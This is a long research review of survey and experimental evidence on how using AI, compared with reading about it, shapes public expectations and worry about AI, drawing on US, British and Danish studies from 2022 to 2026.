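In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff many of the same questions in August 2026. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which suggests that occasional users' views of AI are not simply out of date. They disagreed about the future. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, while only 5% of US workers thought this about theirs.

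A Korean-language summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It reports that the researchers attribute the gap to the two groups' different experience of AI's capabilities.

Anthropic's staff have unusual experience with AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff who have used one version after another have seen how fast AI improves as well as how good it is, which could explain why they agree with the public about AI today but not about AI in 2030. But they don't see everything their agents do, because just reading all of it would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

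But staff differ from the public in more than how much they use AI. They chose to work at an AI company, they stand to gain if it succeeds, and they hear colleagues describe models that don't exist yet. Many also write software, which AI does better than it does most other work. Sacher and colleagues' comparison can't separate these influences from the effect of use. A better test would compare employees who joined at the same time and do similar work but differ in how much they use AI.

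The surveys offer some evidence that people extend what they believe about their own tasks to society. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The inference could also go the other way, with people who expect AI to transform the economy assuming that it will transform their own jobs too.

The groups also differed on how much time AI saves. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the typical forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, according to PyTorchKR. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to this difference. METR's programmers had been wrong about their own time savings even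 when asked right after the work.

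## What experiments on AI use and AI information have found

Surveys such as the one comparing Anthropic's staff with the public can't separate the effect of using AI from other differences between the groups. Researchers can isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to use an AI system or not. Several teams ran such trials in 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot. Other researchers randomly assigned people to read about AI's dangers or benefits. Use and reading can each change people's views, but researchers rarely asked about the same judgments across these trials.

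### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

The most detailed trial of AI use took place in Britain in July 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults three tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts on universal basic income were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it. Everyone then answered questions about AI. The whole session typically took 28 minutes.

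| Statement | Agreed, or thought it likely, without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI or other software will replace me in my job within five years | 19% | −2.7 points (could be chance) |
| I will lose my job within five years because others are better with technology | 9% | +0.2 points (could be chance) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 points |
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 points |
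| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 points |

Before the trial, Haslberger and colleagues registered the prediction that people who used ChatGPT would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI. They found less fear instead, so the result is unlikely to come from bias toward what they expected.

The result is also some evidence against the idea that use mainly changes what people think about risks to themselves. Participants' average judgment of the risk to their own jobs didn't change, while their judgment of the threat to humanity changed most. Few participants were worried about their jobs to begin with, so those figures couldn't have fallen much, but they could have risen a lot. The average also hides a difference between women and men. Without ChatGPT, 13% of women and 8% of men thought they would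 lose their job to someone with better technological skills. With ChatGPT, 7% of women and 10% of men thought so.

Three things could explain why using ChatGPT for tasks such as tidying up an email made AI seem less of a threat to humanity. Participants may have learned something about the technology's limits. When asked to write in their own words about AI and the labor market, those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about what AI can't do and slightly less about job losses. Or, as the affect heuristic predicts, a pleasant half hour may have made their answers to every question about AI more favorable. They may also have guessed that the researchers who encouraged them to use ChatGPT thought well of it, and answered accordingly. The trial can't separate these explanations, and they have different implications. If people were reassured because ChatGPT seemed limited, a much more capable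 system might alarm them.

The participants weren't typical of the public. For privacy reasons, they all had to have a ChatGPT account already, and only 5,350 of the 34,211 people whom the polling company YouGov asked that spring had one. Two thirds of the participants were men. But 23% said they never used ChatGPT, and only 30% used it at least once a week. The results were similar without the frequent users, though less certain because the sample was smaller. Haslberger and colleagues expect complete beginners to react more strongly. That is plausible, but people who sign up early for a new technology may also be more inclined to like it.

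Participants who had used ChatGPT wanted fewer limits on AI but more government help for workers. Their support for publicly provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Support for a job guarantee and for unemployment benefits rose less, and those increases could more easily be due to chance. In the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), the researchers claim only that using ChatGPT strengthens support for "activating" policies, which help people find or keep work. They suggest that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought that others might not. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

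### Conversations with a chatbot

Shorter and less practical encounters have had weaker effects. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the rest did not. Those who talked to the chatbot feared it less and enjoyed it more, but became more critical and realistic about its abilities. They also feared AI less in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but their fear of it in more abstract or speculative areas did not change, and neither did their hopes for what AI could do for society.

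This is roughly what one would expect from the psychometric findings on familiarity and dread. The British result on the threat to humanity fits less well, possibly because the experiments were small. If Schmidt and colleagues had asked two groups of 110 people each a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 13 points either way, so they could easily have missed a fall of 10 points. Rating scales are usually more sensitive, but the experiments could still have missed a small effect.

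The tasks also differed. Someone who gets a good rewrite of an awkward email has seen AI do something useful, while someone who chats with it may only have found it friendly. Participants in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* only chatted. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, the researchers recruited 402 US residents in June 2023 and had a randomly chosen group spend at least 10 minutes with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima before taking a survey. The rest went straight to the survey. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, the conversation made no significant difference to overall attitudes, except that people became less interested in talking to another chatbot. Most participants, according to the paper's abstract, disagreed with the gloomiest views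 of AI, so a pleasant chat could not have reassured them much.

Two other experiments also found little or no difference in people's attitudes to AI after they talked with one. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, 52 people spent one period having friendly conversations with an AI and another writing a journal. Their average attitude to AI chatbots was 3.37 after the conversations and 3.40 after the journal. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* reports that general attitudes to AI were the same before and after a counseling chat, whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human.

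In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) gave participants three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it at all made people more accepting of AI, and the increase was greatest among those who explored it with some guidance and no practical goal. Exploring also encouraged what Flaßhoff and colleagues call solutionism, the belief that technology can solve every major problem, and it could leave people with uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do in future.

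The effect may depend on whether a session gets people thinking about what AI could do. Guided exploration invites this, unlike a chat about one's day. If so, part of the effect comes from people's imagination rather than from what they saw the system do, and the guidance may work partly as description. But acceptance differs from perceived risk, since a person can welcome AI and still consider it dangerous.

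### The Danish panel

These experiments lasted about an hour at most, apart from the one with repeated friendly conversations. A Danish panel survey covered a longer period but did not control who used AI. In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, it asked 5,899 people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks, and it asked the same people again in 2024. By then 1,195 of them had tried ChatGPT, though only 155 used it often.

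The clearest difference was among the 2,236 people who had been unsure in 2022. Of those who went on to try ChatGPT, 29% (65 of 226) came to think that the benefits were greater, compared with 14% (272 of 2,010) of those who didn't try it. A gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes.

People in the survey chose for themselves whether to try ChatGPT, so the results don't establish that trying it doubles the chance that an undecided person comes to favor medical AI. In 2022, before any of them could have used it, 62% of the future users already saw net benefits in healthcare AI, compared with 35% of the others. The future users were also younger, better educated and more often male. Comparing only people who were unsure at the start removes the difference in their stated opinions, but not differences in curiosity or in what they read. A woman who takes an interest in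 AI in 2023 might try ChatGPT and also read about AI that spots tumors. If the articles changed her mind, the change would still look like an effect of using ChatGPT.

Other results from the panel suggest that trying ChatGPT may be linked to having an opinion more than to having a favorable one. People who already had an opinion in 2022 were less likely to become unsure if they tried ChatGPT, but they did not become more positive or more negative. And before the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the local population, undecided people who tried ChatGPT were more likely than those who didn't to move to any definite opinion, including that the risks were greater.

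Even without these problems, neither the panel nor the trials could show that use changes people's minds more than description does. They compare people who used a chatbot with people who did something else, such as editing an email unaided or writing a journal, or who went straight to a questionnaire. In the British trial, using ChatGPT lowered the share of people who call AI a serious threat by about 10 percentage points, but the trial doesn't show whether a two-page article about ChatGPT would have lowered it by a smaller or larger amount.

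### An algorithm as boss

One trial assigned both experience and description at random. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran it in 2023 with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), the main result was that direct experience had little effect on what people thought of AI in government, while information had a significant effect.

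The trial began with a survey in which workers said whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human official for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who should receive food stamps. The survey also offered two further jobs. One paid $3 and supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture, and the other paid $1.

Three days later, the workers were told which job they had got. Some were told that an algorithm had chosen, others that a named member of staff had. In fact, the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and the two jobs were identical. In both, workers read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative they were.

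Some workers read descriptions of AI in the form of eight comments, seven of them either favorable or unfavorable. A favorable comment might be that AI can judge more consistently than tired or emotional humans. An unfavorable one might be that a system that never records race can still discriminate through factors correlated with race, such as living in a low-income neighborhood. The remaining workers read about the future of fashion. Four to seven days later, all the workers received an invitation to what looked like an unrelated survey from a different employer, which repeated the questions about public decisions. Of the 2,375 workers invited to take part, 1,502 finished.

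Having an algorithm as boss had no detectable effect on support for algorithms in government. The estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on the researchers' index of support, and the margin of error around the largest reached only about 0.025. Favorable comments about AI raised the same index by 0.043 to 0.045, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the small estimates. Whether the algorithm had given a worker the good job or the bad one made no difference either, and the result was the same when the researchers asked immediately after the job.

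About a week later, nearly three quarters of the workers with an algorithmic boss correctly remembered that they had one. As a group, they were less satisfied with their assignment than workers with a human boss, and they put less effort into the work. Some complained that an algorithm couldn't know how they would perform. Although they resented being judged by an algorithm, their views on police patrols did not change.

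The comments changed opinions on some decisions much more than on others. Workers who read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Workers who read unfavorable comments were 8 points less likely. Neither set had much effect on opinions about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was initially lowest. Initial skeptics became more favorable after reading about the benefits, and initial supporters became less favorable after reading about the risks. Optimistic comments about fashion had no effect, so the changes were not simply due to readers' moods.

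### Is a boss a fair test of experience?

Working for an algorithm is arguably not hands-on use. Like the woman whose welfare claim an algorithm rejects, the worker receives a decision but doesn't use the tool that made it. The worker learns only whether she will earn $1 or $3, and can't tell whether the algorithm judged her accurately. Someone who uses a chatbot for an afternoon sees dozens of answers and can check many of them.

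The British trial partly supports this objection. Support for limiting AI, which is also an opinion about policy, fell 8 points after people used a tool for half an hour. The results from the American workers therefore don't show that experience with AI never affects what people want governments to do.

But in one respect the workers had a better chance than any chatbot user of learning something relevant, because an algorithm had just sorted them into winners and losers and the survey asked about algorithms that do the same to citizens. If experience with one use of AI easily changed people's views of other uses, it should have done so here. Drafting emails with a chatbot is much less relevant to judging algorithms used in parole decisions. Timing may also matter, since the British participants answered minutes after using ChatGPT and nobody asked them again the following week.

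The comparison also favored the comments. They dealt directly with what AI might do to society, which is close to what the survey asked. The researchers paid workers to rate every comment, name the most convincing one and explain why. Few people read the news that carefully. The study therefore compared a single decision by an unseen algorithm with eight relevant arguments and a writing exercise. The safest conclusion is that people apply good arguments they have read about a question, but may not think of an experience that only resembles what it asks about.

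That would count against the premise that people generalize from their experience of AI to AI in general. The researchers suggest that any transfer might be narrower. For example, a bad experience with a hiring algorithm could turn people against government hiring algorithms without affecting their view of algorithms that allocate school budgets. They did not test this, but a survey would come closer to testing it if it asked people whom an algorithm had refused a visa or a benefit about both similar and dissimilar decisions.

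### Reading about catastrophe

Other experiments have tested descriptions of AI risk without having participants use AI. The largest are the three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, conducted with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductory texts about AI threatening humanity's existence, about its present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

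Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that increase could have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so some apparent effects would have turned up by chance.

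Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk expected present-day harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the next experiment. In another, headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing present-day harms. People considered present-day harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that these results concern individuals. Headlines about extinction could still affect where institutions put their money and attention.

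In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger treatment than five headlines. Between January and May 2026, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, which the researchers labeled "Doomsday". Participants had to pass a comprehension test after each article, and they answered questions about AI before and after the reading.

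Readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The evidence for this change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data fitted a change that many times better than no change. Readers also had less faith that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). They did not change their minds about whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other experts. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their minds about humans losing control of AI, which is surprising because they had read so much about disaster.

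In this part of the study, Hou and colleagues compared the readers only with their earlier selves, so some of the change could come from answering questions about AI twice in one sitting. The questions on safety testing and loss of control also differed between the two surveys, and everyone got the same set first. If the second set of testing questions invited gloomier answers, readers would have seemed to lose faith in testing even if they hadn't. The question about AI's effect on society did not have this second problem, so it is the better evidence.

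Another 718 participants read neutral articles about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half the articles used words that make software sound human, such as "think", and the rest did not. This wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. An article's content seems to affect readers' opinions of AI more than its style does.

### Which judgments moved

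The table puts the trials side by side. "No comparable result" means that none of the experiments above reports one.

| Judgment | After use or other experience | After description |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot itself | Less fear and more enjoyment (Schmidt and colleagues) | No comparable result |
| AI in medicine | Less fear (Schmidt and colleagues) | No comparable result |
| Losing one's own job | No clear change (Haslberger and colleagues) | No comparable result |
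| AI replacing experts in general | No comparable result | No change (Hou and colleagues) |
| AI's effect on society | More people saw benefits outweighing drawbacks (Haslberger and colleagues) | Less positive after reading about dangers (Hou and colleagues) |
| Catastrophe | Fewer people saw a serious threat to humanity (Haslberger and colleagues), but fear in speculative areas did not change (Schmidt and colleagues) | AI seemed more capable of causing it (Hoes and Gilardi) |
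| Algorithms in government decisions | No change after working for one (King's College London) | Changed in the direction of the comments (King's College London) |

Where both columns report a change, use made people more relaxed and reading made them more worried. This may be because the people who used ChatGPT had mostly found it helpful, while the people who read had mostly read about disasters, rather than because use and reading have different effects. Reading favorable material made the American workers more favorable, and no trial of use gave its participants a chatbot that cheated or harmed them.

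The sizes of the effects can't be compared either, because one is a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of people who agree with a statement and another is a rise of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The trials also asked different questions of different populations in different years.

The table shows that descriptions can change people's judgments of AI, sometimes for days. This rules out the most extreme version of the claim, that people learn about AI only by using it. The table also shows that using AI can shift people's general beliefs about it, at least for a few minutes, even when the use has almost no bearing on those beliefs.

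### Chatbots of 2023

Most of the trials of AI use took place in 2023, and the systems could do far less than today's. Schmidt and colleagues used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. Only 15% of the American workers were familiar with ChatGPT when they took their first survey. In the Danish panel's second survey, in 2024, a quarter of those who hadn't tried ChatGPT had never heard of it.

Nobody in these trials used an agent. The chatbots of that period only gave users text, while an agent can do damage before its user has read anything, so the results may not carry over to agents. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports that the researchers behind the British trial accept that people's fears about their own jobs may grow as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

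Novelty probably mattered as well, since half an hour with ChatGPT could surprise people in 2023. A daily user would learn nothing from the same half hour, so repeating the British trial today with the same three tasks might well show no effect. That result wouldn't show that experience no longer matters, because the control group would already have used ChatGPT.

### Testing use against description

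A few experiments come close to comparing hands-on use of AI with descriptions of it. Cabrera (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, compared people who worked with an AI's help to people who also read short descriptions of how the AI behaved. The descriptions generally made people more accurate, but added little where people were right about 90% of the time by themselves, because those people could already spot and fix the AI's errors. The experiment measured people's accuracy, not how risky they thought the AI was.

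*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared while people were using a chatbot. With the warnings, participants thought fewer of the chatbot's answers were correct. Their overall trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which could be chance. Yet 27 of the 45 participants said afterward that they had become warier of chatbots even without the warnings. The trust questionnaire may have missed this change, or participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The warnings' effect on how people judged particular answers is therefore clearer than any effect on their general view of chatbots.

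Both experiments combined use with description. A direct comparison needs some people who only use the system and others who only read about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used a similar design for policy risks unrelated to AI. One group worked with an AI to write a scenario about the risk in their own lives, one read a ready-made story about the same risk, and a third received a placebo. In the paper's second study, writing changed attitudes more than reading did, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers normally vary). In the first, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Writing a story about a risk is still quite different from living with it, but the same three-group design would work for AI.

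Suppose a company wants to know whether using an agent affects its staff more than reading about it. It could pick employees at random to use the agent on their own mail for a month. Each would have a partner who doesn't use the agent but receives a written record of how many of the user's messages it handled, how many it got wrong, and how badly. A third group would read the agent's record across the whole company, including rare failures that most users never saw. A fourth group would get neither the agent nor a record. After the month, all four groups would answer the same questions about risks to themselves and to society, then decide whether to let the agent send mail unchecked.

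Comparing the users with their partners would show what experience adds when both have the same facts. If use has the stronger effect, the users' answers should differ more from the fourth group's than their partners' answers do. Comparing the partners with the readers of the full record would show how much depends on sampling error, meaning the failures that a single user happens to miss.

Such a trial would have to be large. If about half the people agree with a statement, a researcher needs roughly 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. That is enough to compare use with no use, if the effect is as big as it was in Britain. But reading would probably change people's minds too, so the difference between users and readers would be smaller. If it were 5 points, each group would need about 1,570 people.

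## Why use of AI and worry about it have risen together

In the British trial, half an hour with ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a serious threat. But Americans have become more worried as chatbots have spread, which is the opposite of what we would expect if use generally had that effect. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew reworded the question in between, so the exact increase is uncertain. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 38% in 2022, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

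Yet people who use AI daily are slightly less worried about it than people who don't, though most of them still worry. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 68% of Americans who use AI daily said it worried them, compared with 74% of all Americans, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). If about a quarter of Americans use AI every day, as Pew found for chatbots, then about 76% of everyone else would be worried.

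### When worry rose

Most of the increase in Pew's measure came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Hands-on use can hardly have caused that jump, because only 18% of adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023. To account for all 14 points, nearly four in five of those users would have had to become more concerned than excited. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also finds a sudden change between 2022 and 2023 and little movement afterward.

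Use of AI and worry about it have both risen since 2022, but mostly at different times. Whether worry is still rising depends on the survey question and the starting year. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. The level of worry depends less on wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys based on random samples and finds more negative than positive views in all of them.

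Young adults are the clearest exception to the plateau. The table combines figures on concern from McClain and Park with figures on chatbot use from Gottfried and colleagues' *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 39% | 55% |
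| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 59% | 59% |

Use grew in every age group, while concern rose steeply in the youngest group and fell among people aged 50 to 64. Use grew most, by 20 points, among people in their thirties and forties, but their concern rose by only 4 points. More use evidently doesn't consistently produce either more worry or less.

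### The worried West

Gallup, working with Microsoft, surveyed people in 37 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West." Canada, the Netherlands, Britain and New Zealand all ranked near the top for worry.

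Frequent use cannot fully explain the rise in worry. Singapore had the largest share of daily users, at 46%, and over 80% of Singaporeans who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Gault also reports that positive feelings were generally more common in countries where more people used AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies both use and trust AI more than people in advanced ones, even after adjusting for age and education.

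People in Western countries may worry more for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* suggests that generative AI threatens service work, which employs more people in richer countries. Comparing countries also can't show how using AI affects a person. Canadians could be more worried than Singaporeans even if every Canadian who tried a chatbot became calmer.

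### Personal risk and societal risk

The main candidate explanation for why AI use and worry have risen together builds on the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that the media affect people's judgments about society but not their judgments about their own risk. Tyler and Cook proposed it in *Mass media and judgments of risk* (1984), after researchers had disagreed about whether news reports change how people judge risks, and their three studies supported it. To explain the trends in AI, we must also assume that people judge their own risk mainly from experience. Someone could then find her chatbot harmless and use it more every month, while becoming more alarmed about AI from reading the news.

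In *Impersonal Influence* (1998), the political scientist Diana Mutz argues that people often don't connect what happens to them with politics. A man who loses his job may blame his boss or bad luck, and see a national problem only when he learns that many others have lost theirs. By the same reasoning, someone may have a good year with a chatbot and not see it as relevant to how governments should treat AI. The American workers who disliked having an algorithm as boss, but didn't change their opinions of algorithms in government, fit this account.

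People's views of how AI affects them can differ widely from their views of how it affects people in general. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report on an Elon University poll from May 2026 in which 42% of chatbot users thought AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% thought it had made it worse. But only 15% of adults were confident that people in general would keep their ability to think critically, while 55% were not confident. News coverage could explain this difference, but so could the third-person effect, a long-established tendency to think that harmful influences affect other people more than oneself. That tendency would produce the same difference even in someone who never read the news.

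Jobs offer a better test because pollsters have asked more than once about both US jobs overall and people's own jobs. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% the year before. But only 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, up from 15%, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026).

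That gap is weak evidence for Tyler and Cook, because if AI eliminated 18% of jobs, the 79% could be right about the country and the 18% right about themselves. The trends are more informative, but they fit Tyler and Cook less well, since personal fear rose along with societal fear, and by a larger proportion. Either news affects personal judgments too, or workers' experience of AI has become more threatening.

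The size of the gap also depends on what pollsters ask, because people can worry about losing their jobs without thinking it likely. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development is moving too fast* (2026) asked about worry instead of likelihood. In that poll, 56% of Americans with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

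In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) used data on 5,145 workers whom Pew surveyed in December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford looked at how this gap relates to AI use. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy AI users also expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of lighter users. Among those who didn't, the figure was 9% for both heavy and lighter users.

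Ford concludes that use makes a general worry personal. This partly supports the idea that experience shapes personal judgments, although in a more alarming direction than the puzzle requires. But workers who expected a "major impact" may have expected a good one. ChatGPT was also only weeks old, so these workers must mostly have used other kinds of AI. The link may also arise because people whose jobs are more exposed to AI use it more, which Ford accepts the data can't rule out. The figures also count against a strict reading of Mutz, since workers who expected a major impact on others were at least five times as likely as other workers to expect one on themselves.

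The experiments also give the hypothesis mixed support. Headlines about existential risk changed judgments about society, as Tyler and Cook would expect, but so did half an hour of using ChatGPT in the British trial.

### Who starts using AI, and when

The difference between users and non-users may not result from use. People who worry about AI have a reason to avoid it. In a Pew survey reported by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. About seven in ten non-users said they were unlikely to start within a year. Before ChatGPT existed, people in the Danish panel who later used it already viewed medical AI more favorably than those who did not.

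Selection of this kind could explain why users are calmer, but not why they have become more worried. Early users tend to be enthusiasts. As chatbots spread to offices and search engines, more hesitant people start using them, so the average user becomes more worried even if nobody's opinion changes. The average non-user becomes more worried too, because the calmest non-users are the ones who start using chatbots.

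An invented town of 1,000 adults shows how use of AI and worry about it can rise together. In the first year, 200 adults use AI, and 40 of them are worried. Of the 800 non-users, 460 are worried. In the second year, another 300 people start using AI, 120 of them worried, and nobody changes their mind. In the third year, nobody starts or stops using AI. Use reassures 30 of the worried users, but a run of bad news alarms 100 people who had been calm, 40 of them users and 60 non-users.

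| Year | Worried users | Worried non-users | Worried adults in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 of 200 (20%) | 460 of 800 (58%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| 2 | 160 of 500 (32%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 170 of 500 (34%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 570 of 1,000 (57%) |

Users are less worried than non-users every year, but worry rises in both groups every year. Without using AI, 200 of the 500 users would have been worried, so use lowered worry among users by 6 points, to 34%. A pollster who followed only the users would see worry rise from 20% to 34% and might conclude that using AI makes people more worried. A pollster who compared users with non-users in the third year would find a gap of 46 points and might conclude that use greatly reduces worry.

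We can identify the second year from the total, because the total doesn't change when people move between groups. Since 2023, Pew's overall figure for concern has stayed roughly flat while use has climbed, so new users could account for any recent rise in worry among American users. They can't account for the jump in overall concern from 2022 to 2023 or for the change among young adults. About a sixth of the people aged 18 to 29 are replaced every two years. Replacement alone could explain that group's 16-point rise in concern only if nearly everyone who left was unconcerned and nearly everyone who joined was concerned.

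### Worse news, better systems and harms that use reveals

Something must therefore have changed people's minds, and the news is an obvious possibility. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to about half in 2026. Much of what they heard was alarming. Begeek mentions mass layoffs, disappearing entry-level jobs and cases of psychosis linked to AI, and Gault points to company insiders who warn that AI could end all life on Earth.

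But hearing more doesn't always go with worrying more. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44%, while Pew's overall measure of concern hardly moved. Young adults have heard the most and have become more worried, but they are also among the heaviest users, so we can't separate the effect of news on them from the effect of use.

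Better AI could increase both use and worry. A system that writes good legal letters is more useful to a clerk and a bigger threat to her job. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people at driving, financial advice and medical advice fell by 5 to 7 points between 2023 and 2026, depending on the task. If people worry because AI works, it is less surprising that users are calm while the public is worried. Ipsos finds that the same people are often both excited and nervous.

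Heavier use may also expose harms that a beginner doesn't notice. In the Elon poll, 51% of users said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least sometimes when using chatbots, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on them, and 22% had felt manipulated. Pew's figures imply that about 30% of chatbot users under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, versus about 9% of those 65 and over. Gallup (2025) found that people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week were more hopeful than others about AI in medicine but more pessimistic about misinformation.

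These harms are mild, and common enough for users to notice within a few months. A user could become uneasy about dependence or misinformation this way while learning nothing about rare disasters. The same poll also gives little sign that these harms outweigh the benefits. Far more users said AI had improved their creativity (45%) than worsened it (8%), and only 13% often felt anxious when they thought about AI.

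### Panel data that could decide

Researchers can't separate these explanations with polls that survey new people each time. They need to follow the same people for several years, starting before some of them use AI. The Danish panel study did this, but its participants were surveyed only twice, and only about healthcare. Pew may already have some of the necessary data, because everyone in its February and June 2026 surveys belonged to the same standing panel. It could link the answers of members who took part in both, and in earlier surveys.

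The explanations predict different things about individuals. If worried people avoid AI, those who start using it next year should already be less worried this year than those who don't, and starting should not change how worried they are. If using AI reassures people, their worry should fall after they start, compared with similar people who start a year later. If worry among users is rising because more worried newcomers are joining them, each user's answers should stay about the same from year to year while the average rises.

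If news is causing the rise in worry, users and non-users should become more worried in the same weeks, particularly those who follow the news closely. On Tyler and Cook's account, news should raise people's fears for society more than their fears for themselves. If use reveals harms, people who spend more hours using AI should worry more, mainly about the harms they say they have encountered. The effect of better systems is harder to isolate, since new models make headlines as soon as they come out. Researchers could compare subscribers who get a new model immediately with free users who have to wait, because both groups see the same headlines.

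Such a panel would also need better questions about jobs. Pollsters could ask each worker how likely she is to lose her job to AI within five years, and what share of all workers will lose theirs to AI in that time. In a representative sample of workers, the average answers to the two questions should roughly match. If the average answer to the second were much higher, workers would be more pessimistic about others than about themselves, and researchers could check whether the gap shrinks when someone starts using AI or grows when she reads more about it.

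## Rare failures and the people who test AI systems

Serious AI failures may be thousands of times rarer than the laziness and dependence that chatbot users mention in polls. Most users will never see one. Professional testers also struggle to find them, because even a large test covers a tiny fraction of what a system does after release.

### What 1,000 uses can reveal

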